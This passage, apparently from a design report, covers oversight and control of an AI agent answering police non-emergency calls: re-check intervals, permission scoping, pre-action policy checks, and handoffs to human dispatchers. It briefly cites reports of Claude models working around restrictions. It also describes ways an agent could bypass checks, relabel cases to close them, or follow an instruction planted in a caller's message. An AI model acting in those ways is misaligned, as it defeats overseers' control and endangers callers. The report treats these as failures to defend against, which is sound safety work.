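Nurses at a clinic in Thailand assessed 421 patients twice, both times face to face, so the results don't reflect a difference between telephone and in-person assessment. *Factors related to changes in severity among adult and older adult patients* reports that most patients stayed at the same severity level and that increases were more common among older adults. These patients had travelled to an outpatient clinic, so they were probably less ill than people who call an ambulance. A police service would have to measure for itself how often noise complaints become more serious.

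### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose the agent re-checks open cases every four hours, and each check detects 80% of the cases that have become serious. A case can change at any moment between two checks, so on average the next check is two hours away. One time in five, that check misses the change and the case waits another four hours, and so on. If *T* is the time between checks and *d* is the share that each one detects, then:

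Average delay = *T* × (0.5 + (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*)

In this case, that is 4 × (0.5 + 0.2 ÷ 0.8), or three hours. The term 0.2 ÷ 0.8 is the average number of failed checks before one succeeds.

In this example, checking more often reduces the delay more than checking more accurately. Perfect checks would cut the average delay from three hours to two, while doubling the frequency without improving the checks would cut it to an hour and a half. An assault may be over in minutes, so a police service would need much shorter intervals. With checks every 20 minutes, the average delay would be 15 minutes.

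The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, so that each check has an 80% chance of catching a case the previous one missed. The checks are unlikely to be independent if the same model reads the same record each time. In the worst case, the model misses the same fifth of the cases at every check.

| Checks since the case became serious | Still undetected if the checks are independent | Still undetected if the agent misses the same cases every time |
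|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20% | 20% |
| **2** | 4% | 20% |
| **3** | 0.8% | 20% |

If 200 noise complaints a year became serious after intake and each check missed 20% of them, three independent checks would together miss about two. Three identical checks would all miss the same 40, even if they ran every minute.

The usual performance figure, the average delay among detected cases, would hide the problem because it leaves out the 40 missed cases. If the agent either detects a case at the first check or never does, that average is only two hours, which is better than the three hours the police service expected. The service should count the missed cases separately, using later assault reports to find them.

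### Whether models change their minds

There is some reason to expect an agent to repeat an early mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises studies in which language models settled on a wrong reading of an incomplete request and then struggled to recover as the conversation continued. "The neighbours are making a noise again" is incomplete in this way, since the caller gives the important details later, if at all.

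The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on the same tasks, given either in a single message or spread over several. Average accuracy was 36 percentage points lower when the tasks were spread out. When the user also proposed a change, accuracy fell by a further 6 points if the user accepted it and 8 if the user rejected it. The drop was similar when the proposal and the decision were all in one message, so part of the difficulty is working out which instructions still apply. But GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks in every version of the conversation. Models did worse on mathematics and databases.

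*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that requirements that did not stand out influenced models less as a conversation went on. Models also went ahead with tasks before the preconditions were met, and longer reasoning reduced this only slightly. An agent on a police line might similarly hear early in a call that there is a child in the flat, spend two minutes on the address, and close the case without following up about the child.

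Models can also revise their assessments too readily. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites evidence that models in medical conversations may drop a correct early assessment in favour of a later suggestion. The agent could make the same mistake if a caller mentions screaming and then adds "it's probably the television". None of these studies used emergency calls, so the police service should use its test scripts in which a case turns serious late, and add some in which the caller takes back an alarming remark.

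### Who should do the re-checking

The agent can reassess its own case, a second model can read it, or software can apply fixed rules to it. No published study appears to compare all three on the same open cases, but the methods are likely to fail in different ways.

| | The agent itself | A second model | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information used** | The whole conversation, including its own label | The caller's words, without the label | Times, repeat calls and other records |
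| **Main weakness** | It may repeat its first mistake | It may share the agent's mistake | They miss any danger that nobody wrote a rule for |
| **Most useful** | During the call | Before the case closes | For as long as the case is open |

Self-assessment takes little extra work and can prompt the agent to ask another question while the caller is still there. It works best if the agent starts again from the caller's words, as the Scottish call-takers do when they open a new call. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites a finding that all of a model's earlier replies can sometimes be removed from a conversation without making its later answers worse. The police service could therefore leave the "noise complaint" label and the agent's summary out of the re-check without losing much, and this would remove one source of the error.

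A second model helps more if it makes different mistakes from the agent. Suppose the agent misses 40 of the 200 cases that become serious, and a second model also misses a fifth of them. Both would miss only eight cases if their errors were independent, but 30 if the second model shared three-quarters of the agent's misses. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, choosing the best model for each of six kinds of task would have raised the score from 77.2% for the best single model to 81.1%. This modest gain depends on knowing in advance which model is best at each kind of task.

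Fixed rules use information that neither model has. If someone in another flat reports screaming, a search by address will connect the two calls, even if both models read the first as a complaint about furniture. If nobody else calls, the only rule that can help is one that sends the case to a person after a certain time. The police service should run the rules throughout and use a second model for cases where the agent recorded some doubt.

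### Letting the agent raise priorities but not lower them

Under a one-way rule, the agent may raise the priority of a case, but only a person may lower it. This extends the principle that the agent's score can only add handoffs to the whole time a case is open. Suppose a woman tells the agent that her partner has hit her, and the agent raises the priority. A man then comes on the line and says that it was a misunderstanding and nobody needs to come. If the agent were allowed to lower the priority, it might believe him and do so.

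The one-way rule also protects cases when the agent judges them inconsistently. If the agent fails to recognise a serious case at one check in five, and its checks are independent, then without the rule it would wrongly lower 20 of every 100 serious cases at the check after it had raised them. The rule prevents this because a single correct reading is enough to keep a case raised.

A single incorrect reading is also enough to raise a case, so false alarms accumulate. Suppose 9,800 of the 10,000 noise complaints are minor and each check wrongly raises 5% of the minor cases not yet raised. One check raises 490 minor cases. Six independent checks, one every 20 minutes for two hours, raise about 2,600, or 26%. If each review takes four minutes, a dispatcher would need about 170 hours a year instead of 33. If the agent raises the same harmless cases every time, the number stays at 490, so repeated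 errors reduce review time but also make re-checking less effective.

English ambulance services used to have a rule of this kind for some of their staff. NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2022) stated that a call to a waiting patient from someone other than a clinician could not lower the patient's priority. NHS England removed the restriction from October 2023, so call-takers can now lower a priority if they use the approved triage tool. The delays that the old rule could cause may have been part of the reason. In the rural Norwegian study, doctors lowered about four priorities for each one they raised, and each case left at too high a priority can delay an ambulance for someone else.

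That change does not justify giving an AI agent the same freedom. The English call-takers are trained people following an approved set of questions. A police service would have to show that its agent lowers priorities safely, and nobody has published such evidence for a police line. The service can limit the burden of false alarms by assigning a dispatcher to review raised cases promptly and lower the harmless ones. If the dispatchers fall behind, the service should correct the check that causes most of the false alarms rather than let the agent clear the backlog.

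People can also lower a priority too soon. When the clinician finally rang the man in Cornwall at 3:15 am, his illness had progressed, but Davies found that his symptoms had changed in a way that made him seem better. He agreed to make his own way to hospital but never went. A flat going quiet can also mislead, because the violence may have stopped or the victim may be unconscious. Before lowering the priority of a case in which someone reported screaming, a dispatcher should have a reason to think the danger is over, such as an officer's visit or a conversation with the woman alone.

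## Enforcing the limits outside the model

A police service can write the one-way rule for priorities into the agent's instructions, or it can build the system so that the agent has no command for lowering a priority. Instructions work only if the agent applies the rule correctly on every call. If the command doesn't exist, the agent can't lower a priority even when it misreads the case or a caller persuades it to try.

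Models do not always stop at a limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models, with minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction, according to the company's explanation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

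*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent cannot misuse a password or access key it never received, however capable the model is. Withholding them prevents only the actions that require them. The agent could still tell a frightened caller that an officer is coming, so the police service also has to instruct the agent about what to say and test whether it complies.

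### Permissions for one case

In security engineering, "least privilege" means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The idea dates from 1975, but organisations mostly set access by job role instead, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so software can read each one and set new permissions for it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to apply least privilege. On the police line, they could work like this:

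- **Tools:** the agent can search police records but has no command for cancelling a patrol car.
- **Steps:** it can search only after the caller has given an address.
- **Details:** it can search only for that address.
- **Data:** the search tells it whether there was a report of violence in the past year, without names.
- **Sub-agents:** any agent that it asks for help gets no more access than that part of the task needs.

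The agent's permissions should also end when its part in the case ends. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can open a file only if a person who may open it has delegated that authority to the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent is in an active session that covers the file. In the paper's example, a user delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent loses access when the hour is up, or earlier if somebody ends the session.

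On a police line, the agent's permissions could end when a dispatcher takes over, so that it can't edit the record afterwards. If the permissions expire before then, the system must pass the case to a person. Otherwise the case would stay open with nobody able to act on it.

Software that sets permissions from a task description will repeat any mistake in the description. If the intake label for an assault is "noise complaint", the agent will get the permissions for a noise complaint. Models are also unreliable at choosing permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted others that were unnecessary or sensitive. The police service should therefore have a person write a fixed list of permissions for each kind of case.

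That list should leave out powerful tools where weaker ones would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that agents often choose the more powerful one. For example, an agent that only needs to add notes to a record should not also be able to edit the whole record, because it might do that instead and erase the caller's remark about shouting.

### A check before each action

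A policy check is a separate program that intercepts each of the agent's commands and compares it with written rules before it takes effect. If the rules are ordinary software, the same command in the same circumstances always gets the same result, and the agent cannot change it by arguing. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes checks at seven points, from when an agent forms a plan to when the system stores a record of what the agent did. Only one of these points, just before an action takes effect, is available in all current agent software.

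Some permitted actions are harmful in combination, such as drafting and approving the same payment. On the police line, an agent might be allowed to relabel a case as a request for information and to close such requests. It could then relabel a noise complaint and close it without asking any safety questions. The check has to account for the agent's earlier actions in the case.

The checks are fast enough for a telephone call. Tallam's program averaged about 5 to 15 millionths of a second per decision. Ibrahim and Li tested theirs on 13 simulated versions of Google Drive and Slack, and the median check took less than seven thousandths of a second even in the largest. Some checks took much longer in the larger versions, so a police service should time the slowest ones too.

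### Suspending an action until a person replies

Tallam's system can escalate an action as well as allow or refuse it. When it escalates, it suspends the agent, saves its place and sends the decision to someone with more authority. The agent continues only after that person replies, and they may let it continue with fewer permissions.

Waiting is usually safe in an office, where a payment held until morning is merely late, but a caller to a police line gets no help while waiting. The police service should therefore suspend only the action in question, such as closing a complaint, so that the agent can keep talking to the caller and can still transfer the call.

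The system's response when nobody replies is just as important. Tallam also describes a pause with an optional time limit, after which the agent carries on from where it stopped. If the police service used such a pause for closures, the agent could close a complaint that no dispatcher had looked at. When the limit expires, the system should instead refuse the closure and move the case up the dispatchers' queue.

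According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company uses a classifier in its own testing that blocks certain actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. A police line could block actions and alert a person in the same way, but ending the task would cut off the caller.

People can answer only so many approval requests. Tallam warns that staff who receive too many, with too little context, will start approving them automatically, and leaves the design of the requests as an open problem. Suppose a centre received 500 complaint calls a day and a dispatcher had to approve every closure. At four minutes per request, the roughly 21 requests arriving each hour would take 83 minutes to answer. The centre would need more than one person doing nothing else, so it should ask for approval only in doubtful cases.

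### Narrower authority for sub-agents

An agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent, such as a second model that translates what a caller says. Under Tallam's rule, no agent in such a chain can pass on a permission it doesn't have. The sub-agent's set of permissions, *K*₂, must therefore be a subset of the agent's set, *K*₁. A sub-agent may use only the unexpired permissions that are in both its own set and every set above it.

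Suppose the police service lets the agent search records, write notes and transfer calls, and the agent gives a sub-agent only the search. The sub-agent can't write notes, and the agent can't let it close cases, because the agent can't close them itself. If a caller's text message contains an instruction to delete the complaint, a sub-agent that translates the message can't carry it out.

Ibrahim and Li also describe a limit on how many times an agent may pass authority on. With a limit of zero, the agent can't use sub-agents. Zero would be a sensible starting point for a police line, because each extra agent is another place where a detail such as "she's screaming" can get lost.

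Every sub-agent should be able to escalate a case directly, even if its other permissions are narrower than those of the agent that called it. For example, a translating sub-agent may be the first to process the words "he's hitting her" in Spanish. If it can only return a translation, whether the case is escalated depends on the main agent.

The evidence for these mechanisms is mostly about whether the software applies its rules correctly:

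| Mechanism | What researchers have tested | What is still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions that expire** | Ibrahim and Li proved that an agent gets access only through a valid delegation and an active session, and timed the checks on invented data | Use on real cases |
| **A check before each action** | Tallam ran the central program with a simulated agent | Checks at all seven points with a working agent |
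| **Suspension until a person replies** | Tallam included it in the program but reports no test with people | How well people decide, and how quickly |
| **Narrower authority for sub-agents** | Tallam's program calculated the permissions correctly in 5,000 random chains and rejected 5,000 attempts to expand them | Use with working sub-agents |
| **Limits on chain length, and approval by several people** | Nothing | Ibrahim and Li explain how to add both, but left them out of their main model |

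### Closure as a controlled action

These mechanisms all prevent an agent from doing something it shouldn't, but on a police line harm often comes from inaction. None of the seven threats Tallam lists is a failure to act, and Tallam acknowledges that the system won't improve an agent that makes poor decisions within its authority. An agent that gives the man in the block of flats the noise office's number and says goodbye has used only permissions that any noise agent needs.

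The police service should therefore require the agent to get permission before closing a case. It also has to separate closing the case from ending the call, since callers can hang up whenever they like. After the call, the case stays open for its two hours of re-checks. If the system hasn't approved the closure by then, it sends the case to a dispatcher, even if the agent has done nothing.

The permission to close a case has to cover every way of removing it from the staff's view. Tallam describes a similar problem with a customer support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could pay out the same sum as several small credits. The solution is to require approval for paying out money by any route. A police agent could get rid of a complaint by merging it with another, relabelling it or postponing its next check until next year, so the system should treat all of these as closure.

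The agent may end a call without transferring it only if:

1. The record contains a clear answer to every question in the admission rule, linked to the caller's own words.
2. No trigger has applied, and the agent's score has stayed below the threshold for handing over.
3. The agent's last question was whether the caller could hear anything new, and the answer was "no".

It may close the case only if those conditions still hold and:

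4. Every re-check took place on time.
5. A new search of police records finds nothing about the address since the call.
6. No member of staff has taken over the case or raised its priority.

The third and fifth conditions deal with cases where the rules permit an action but the evidence for it is out of date, a problem described in *Trust Is Not a Score*. For example, a caller who heard no shouting at the start of the call may hear shouting two minutes later. The paper proposes a veto over the whole task in addition to the checks on single actions.

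Software can confirm that the record contains a "no", but not that the "no" is true. In the earlier example of 10,000 complaints, these conditions can stop the agent from closing the 140 serious cases in which callers answered "yes" or "don't know", but not the 60 in which they answered "no". If the agent wrongly recorded a tenth of the 140 answers as "no", it could close another 14 serious cases. A second model could catch some of these errors by comparing each recorded answer with what the caller said.

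An agent that can't close a case may also try again with different answers. The system should let the agent add answers but not replace them, and should pass the case to a person once it has twice refused to close it.

### One call through the system

Suppose the man in the block of flats rings at 11:00 pm and says there is a party upstairs. The telephone system opens a case and gives the agent its permissions. The agent asks a sub-agent to search the records. The sub-agent has access to that one address for one minute, and it finds nothing. The man says he can hear music but no shouting. The complaint meets the admission rule, so the agent keeps the call.

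At 11:02, while the agent is reading out the noise office's number, the caller says, "Hang on, she's screaming. I think he's hitting her." Suppose the agent fails to react and tries to end the call.

| Check | Information it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | The case is open and assigned to this agent | Allows the agent to end the call |
| **Answers** | The label "noise complaint" and a full set of safe answers | Allows it |
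| **Triggers** | The words "screaming" and "hitting" in the transcript | Refuses, and transfers the call to a dispatcher |
| **Last question** | The agent has not asked whether he can hear anything new | Refuses |
| **Timer** | Two minutes have passed | Takes no action yet |

If the system had checked only the permissions and the recorded answers, it would have let the agent hang up, because both had been correct a minute earlier. The trigger check depends on the transcript, so it finds nothing if the speech recognition software wrongly writes "streaming" and "heating". Even then, the agent has to ask its last question, which gives the man a second chance to report the violence.

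If he hangs up before answering, the agent hasn't finished its questions, so the admission rule requires a member of staff to ring him back. If the screaming starts at 11:20, after the call has ended normally, none of the checks on the call can detect it. The violence will then be discovered only if a re-check during the two hours picks it up or somebody else reports it.

### When the checking system fails

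Tallam's system fails closed, meaning it blocks an action if a required check is unavailable. This is right for closing a case or searching records, but it would be dangerous for transferring a call to a dispatcher, because a fault in the checking system could prevent the caller from reaching one. The agent should be able to transfer a call without anyone's approval, and the telephone system should transfer it automatically if the agent or the checking system stops responding.

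The police service needs enough staff for such a failure. At the centre with 500 complaint calls a day, a four-hour breakdown would send dispatchers about 83 extra calls, which is five and a half hours of work. On a busy night, a manager might be tempted to switch off the checks so the agent can keep taking calls. The service should forbid this in advance and instead let callers with ordinary complaints wait or leave a message for staff.

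If an update accidentally deletes the list of triggers, the system will keep running and approve closures that it should refuse. This is harder to notice than a breakdown. The police service can look for such faults by having software place a test call every hour in which the scripted caller reports screaming. If the agent ends that call without a transfer, the service should take the agent off the line until someone has found the cause.

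The agent may also be able to bypass the checks. Ibrahim and Li's system can protect records only if every attempt to open one goes through it. Before launch, the police service should list every way the agent can end a call or change a case, including through the supplier's own software. It should then try each one with the checking system switched off and confirm that only the transfer to a person still works.

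Someone could also tamper with the checking system, which Tallam says would be catastrophic because it makes every decision. Tallam proposes recording each decision and the facts behind it, so that a separate computer can repeat the decision and compare the results. This works only if the record is intact. When Tallam deleted one entry at random from a linked log, the links revealed the deletion in 88.2% of 2,000 trials. They failed when the missing entry was the last one, which on a police line might be the caller's remark about screaming. Regularly confirming the latest entry separately raised detection to 100%.

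### Who may widen the limits

No agent should be able to widen its own limits or another agent's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that any increase in access require explicit authorisation, and that the deployer decide which actions need it. Access may still change during a task. For example, an agent could gain permission to search an address once the caller has provided the address, if a person approved that step in advance.

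The authorisation has to come from a named person. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and held responsible, whereas nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. People also tend to say when they are unsure, while current AI systems sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. The person deciding should therefore look at the calls themselves as well as the agent's reasons for requesting more access.

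If the system blocks the agent from closing a harmless complaint, a dispatcher can review the case and close it, so nobody needs to widen the agent's limits during a call. The record shows who made the decision.

Changes that affect all calls should need approval from two people, such as the head of the call centre and someone who isn't judged on its workload. This is a simple form of the multi-person approval that Ibrahim and Li describe. It should also apply to changes that look technical, such as the procedures added to San Diego County's agent to reduce call transfers. Each of those procedures widened the delegated scope, so a supplier shouldn't be able to add one without the deployer's approval.

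Temporary changes should expire automatically. After a storm, for example, the police service might let the agent take reports of fallen branches until 6 am. Narrowing the limits should be much easier than widening them. Any dispatcher who hears the agent mishandle a call should be able to immediately stop it from taking that kind of case, and the two approvers can decide the next day whether to let it resume.

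## Handing the case to a person

In the example call, a man says at 11:02 pm that someone upstairs is hitting a woman, and the system transfers him to a dispatcher. Transferring him is correct, but the woman is no safer until the dispatcher answers, understands what the caller heard and sends someone. Police, fire and ambulance services transfer callers to one another every day, and auditors and inspectors have measured some of the failures in those transfers.

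### Nobody is free

Staffordshire Police, in the English Midlands, answers its non-emergency 101 line in two stages, much as a police service with an AI agent would. A triage call-taker answers most calls first and settles about 43% of them. Callers who need someone with specialist training join a second queue. The staff who answer this queue also take 999 calls, which take priority when the centre is busy.

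According to Staffordshire Police's *Public Performance Meeting* (2026), the median wait for a first answer had been two seconds for five months. But only 47% of the callers who joined the second queue got an answer within five minutes. The median wait in that queue was 8.75 minutes in November 2025, according to Corrigan's *AI to help cut police 101 waits in Staffordshire* (2025).

An AI agent is likely to produce the same pattern. Toronto Life's *Toronto police will use AI to reduce wait times for non-emergency calls* describes a caller who waited 12 hours for someone to answer the city's non-emergency line before the call disconnected. A police spokesperson said that AI would end such waits because every caller would get an immediate answer. But if the agent answers in two seconds and then puts the caller in a ten-minute queue, the caller still waits, just later in the call. The deployer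 should measure the time from the start of the call until the caller speaks to someone who can send help.

Toronto also shows how a slow transfer delays other callers. Police call-takers answer all 911 calls there and transfer those that need an ambulance or the fire service. The call-taker has to stay on the line until the other service answers, so they cannot take another emergency call. *Toronto Police Service* (Romeo-Beehler, 2022), a report by the city's auditor general, examined these transfers from 2018 to 2021. The ambulance service answered 96% of them within ten seconds, the provincial police 76% and the fire service 58%.

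Answering times have improved since then. The fire service answered 90% of emergency calls within 11 seconds, according to the City of Toronto's *Status Update on AU13.5 and AU13.6 Recommendations* (2025). The police took an average of 6 seconds to answer 911 calls in June 2026, down from 57 seconds a year earlier, as Demkiw, Johnson and colleagues reported in *Remarks to the Toronto Police Service Board* (2026). They also said that the average response time for the most urgent police calls had risen to 14.9 minutes, and answering quickly helps less when no patrol car is free.

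### The caller hangs up

Callers abandoned 20% of non-emergency calls to Staffordshire Police in the latest year. The national target is below 5%, according to Hello Rayo's *Staffordshire Police told it must improve handling domestic abuse cases*. In July 2026, inspectors called the rate "not an acceptable level", as A Little Bit of Stone reported in *Staffordshire Police rated inadequate for responding to the public*. The Staffordshire Commissioner (2026), who oversees the force, replied that staff had answered faster in recent months, but recognised that the inspectors wanted sustained improvement.

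In November 2025 the force reported a fall from 29.2% to 18.7%. It has changed the measure to include calls that do not go through triage, so the later figure of 20% may not mean the service got worse.

Average waits are a poor guide to how many callers give up. Callers to NHS 111 waited 54 seconds on average and abandoned 3% of calls, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Staffordshire's average in February 2026 was slightly longer, at just over a minute, but its abandonment rate was several times as high. The two services may count abandoned calls differently, and an average doesn't show how long the longest waits were.

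The most worrying figure for a deployer is that 33% of the callers Staffordshire's triage staff decide to transfer hang up before anyone in the second queue answers. About a quarter of those who hang up, or roughly 8% of everyone transferred, have waited at least 20 minutes.

Losses on this scale could keep many serious calls from reaching a person even when the agent correctly hands them over. Suppose an agent correctly hands over 950 of 1,000 serious calls. In a test that ends with the agent's decision, its sensitivity is 95%. If a third of those callers then hang up, only about 630 of the 1,000 reach a person. People reporting an assault may be willing to wait longer than people reporting noise, but some will have to hang up because the violent person has come into the room.

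Toronto's call-takers ring back after every abandoned 911 call if they can see the number. The auditor, Romeo-Beehler, counted 701,971 abandoned calls between January 2018 and July 2021, or 18% of all calls to 911. In 98% of cases the police did not need to send anyone. The other 2% is about 14,000 calls, or 11 a day, which supports ringing back even though most of the calls prove harmless.

Staffordshire has tried ringing back people who abandon 101 calls, and reports that it learned more about why they had called. A police service with an AI agent should ring back at once when it loses an escalated call. But a ringing phone can alert a violent partner, so if the caller may be the victim, the dispatcher should consider sending an officer without ringing first.

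### The call goes to the wrong service

Many callers to the British 101 line need a different organisation. The Home Office notes that staff currently find this out only after the caller has queued and spoken to a handler. The caller then has to start again elsewhere. If a third of callers hung up at each transfer, fewer than half would remain on the line after two transfers.

Sometimes the right service becomes clear only after the transfer. In 2024, Toronto's community crisis service, which sends civilian teams to people in distress, received 2,955 calls through 911 and completed 2,312 of them (78%) without the police. The City of Toronto does not explain what happened to the other 22%. Still, a crisis service needs a quick way to bring in the police when a caller turns out to be in danger.

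An agent that is unsure which service a caller needs should pass the call to a police dispatcher. If the dispatcher decides that another service should handle it, they should stay on the line until that service accepts the call, as Toronto's call-takers do.

### Information goes missing

Even a prompt transfer to the right service can lose what the caller has already said. Toronto's police computer system did not connect with the fire and ambulance systems, so callers had to repeat their address, telephone number and account of the problem. In the calls the auditors reviewed, delays in answering could leave callers frustrated or confused. In March 2025 the city expected to link the systems no earlier than the last quarter of that year. The Toronto Auditor General's *Toronto Police Service* (2026) found that 35 of 51 recommendations from two 2022 reviews, one of which was the 911 audit, were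 still in progress.

A woman who has managed to whisper "he's hitting me" once may be unable to repeat it, so the dispatcher should receive the full record before speaking. The dispatcher should then ask one open question, such as "What is happening now?", because a second listener may notice something the first one missed.

The best-known evidence on handoffs comes from hospitals, where doctors pass their patients to colleagues at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a method called I-PASS in nine children's hospitals. The letters stand for:

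- **Illness severity:** how worried the receiving doctor should be.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far.
- **Action list:** what the receiving doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do about it.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the receiving doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Harm from preventable errors fell 30%, while unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had simply admitted healthier patients. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

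The study compared each hospital before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed to the fall in errors. Doctors also received training and feedback, and three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall. A police service can reasonably copy the structure, but shouldn't expect a form with five headings to produce the same result without the training.

Doubts are easily lost in a handover. In Cleveland, Ohio, in November 2014, a man called 911 about someone pointing a pistol in a park. He said the pistol was "probably fake" and the person was probably a juvenile. The call-taker passed on neither remark. The officers who went to the park expected an armed man, and one of them shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had a replica pistol, within two seconds of arriving.

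### The description is wrong

A wrong label can change the response before anyone reads the rest of the record. Toronto's system gives each type of event a default priority. An assault in progress starts at priority 2, which is for emergencies, and a noisy party starts at priority 4. Staff can change the priority, but they need a reason to check the record. If an agent transfers the neighbour's call under its original label, the dispatcher may leave it at priority 4.

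The description can also affect what officers do when they arrive. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested 306 American officers in a simulator. In one version, the man they encountered quickly pulled out a mobile phone. A dispatcher had told some officers that he appeared to have a gun, others that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and the rest nothing about what he was holding.

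| What the dispatcher had told the officers | Share who shot the man holding a phone |
|---|---|
| **He appears to be holding a gun** | 62% |
| **Nothing about an object** | 28% |
| **He appears to be talking on a phone** | 6% |

These percentages come from one simulated scene and do not predict how often officers would shoot on a real street. But the officers saw the same man make the same movement, so the difference came from what they had heard beforehand. Gillooly's finding from outside the simulator is consistent with this, since officers' own rankings tend to follow the call-taker's.

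An AI summary can do harm by exaggerating danger as well as by understating it. "Violent male attacking female" would get a faster response than "noise complaint", but it would also present the caller's guess to the officers as fact. The agent should pass on the caller's own words, say whether the caller saw or only heard what happened, and list what is still unknown. It can add a conclusion, such as "possible assault", as long as the dispatcher can see the basis for it.

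The summary also has to distinguish "no" from "not asked". "No weapons reported" may mean that the caller saw the man's empty hands or that the agent never asked. Officers reading it on their way to the flat would probably assume the first. Writing "The agent did not ask about weapons" avoids this confusion and lets the dispatcher know what to ask next.

### Each side thinks the other has the case

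In Toronto, the police did not track how long the fire and ambulance services took to answer transferred calls, or discuss the delays with them. Nobody managed the caller's wait during a transfer. The three services revived a joint committee in July 2022, and it now reviews answering times regularly.

An agent that transfers a call may treat its work as finished while the dispatcher, seeing the agent's name on the case, assumes the agent is still asking questions, leaving no one handling the case. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats assigning responsibility as part of delegation, along with assigning the task. A police service can apply this by keeping the agent responsible until a named dispatcher accepts the case, so that the case always has exactly one owner.

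The paper also describes the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for a gap in rank or skill that discourages people from speaking up. A new dispatcher might hesitate to question a confident label from the agent. The agent might also give in when a busy dispatcher says, "That's just noise, deal with it." To prevent this, the police service should not let dispatchers send a case back to the agent. A dispatcher who thinks a case is minor can accept it and lower its priority.

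Giving staff the means to take over does not ensure that they will. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A dispatcher may have a button for joining any of the agent's calls but be on another line when someone on one of those calls starts screaming.

### A handoff procedure

A handoff is complete when a dispatcher has the call, the record and responsibility for the case, and has confirmed this. To confirm, the dispatcher repeats the address and the main danger to the caller, then presses a key to accept. Repeating them takes a few seconds and lets the caller correct mistakes. Until the dispatcher accepts, the agent stays on the line and the case stays at the top of the dispatchers' screens.

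The time limits should depend on the reason for the handoff. The figures below are starting values, except for the 15 seconds, which is Toronto's target for answering 90% of its 911 calls.

| | Someone may be in danger now | The agent is unsure, but nothing suggests present danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Whom the system rings first** | The emergency dispatchers | The non-emergency staff |
| **If nobody accepts** | After 15 seconds, it also rings the supervisor | After two minutes, it offers the caller a call back |
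| **If there is still no answer** | After 30 seconds, it transfers the call to a neighbouring 911 centre | After ten minutes, it moves the case to the emergency dispatchers |
| **If the caller hangs up** | A dispatcher decides at once whether to send officers, and whether ringing back is safe | A member of staff rings back within ten minutes |

The neighbouring centre must agree to this in advance and be able to read the record. Otherwise the caller will have to start again, as in Toronto. If the queue is full, the system should never return the case to the agent or close it.

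While the caller waits, the agent should say that it is connecting them to a person and that nobody has sent an officer yet. False reassurance might stop the caller from seeking help elsewhere, and in the New York case it also made the city liable. The agent can keep listening and ask short questions that help the dispatcher, such as whether the screaming has stopped. It should advise the man not to go upstairs. If he says anything new, the agent adds it to the record without waiting for the dispatcher to accept.

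The record already contains the address, so a dispatcher who accepts the case after the caller has hung up can still send a patrol car straight away.

### The handoff message for one call

The message below covers the call at 11:02 pm, with an invented address.

| Part of the message | Text |
|---|---|
| **Reason for the transfer** | Possible assault in progress. At 11:02 pm the caller said: "Hang on, she's screaming. I think he's hitting her." |
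| **Place** | Flat 12, 40 Mill Street. The caller is in flat 8, directly below. |
| **What the caller has heard** | Music and no shouting at 11:01 pm. A woman screaming at 11:02 pm. |
| **What the caller believes** | A man is hitting the woman. The caller has not said that he saw either of them. |
| **What nobody has established** | Who is in flat 12, and whether anyone has injuries or a weapon or any children are there. The agent has not asked. |
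| **Police records** | Searched at 11:01 pm. No other call about flat 12 in 24 hours and no report of violence there in a year. |
| **Action so far** | The agent first recorded a noise complaint. Nobody has sent officers. |
| **Decision needed** | Whether to send officers now. |
| **If the line drops** | Ring the caller on the number shown. Do not ring flat 12. |

The dispatcher can act on the first two rows alone and read the others while talking to the caller. The search of police records comes lower down because many assaults never lead to a report, so an empty result is weak evidence. An empty result near the top might make the caller's words seem less urgent.

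The record lists the agent's first label as something the agent did, not as a description of the case. The dispatcher may need the label to understand why the agent didn't ask about weapons or children. The label also shows that the situation changed during the call.

Ordinary software can fill in most of the message. It can copy the times, address and search results from the system, and the quotation from the transcript, so the model can't rephrase them. It can also attach a recording of the last ten seconds, so the dispatcher can hear the mistake if speech recognition has transcribed "screaming" as "streaming".

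The model still has to distinguish what the caller heard from what he believes, and to list what is missing. The police service should test these parts separately before launch. Dispatchers could read the messages the model wrote from a set of recorded calls, write down what they would do, then listen to the calls and note any change in their decision. A change from "wait" to "send officers" would mean the message had left out or distorted something important.

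### How many cases one person can cover

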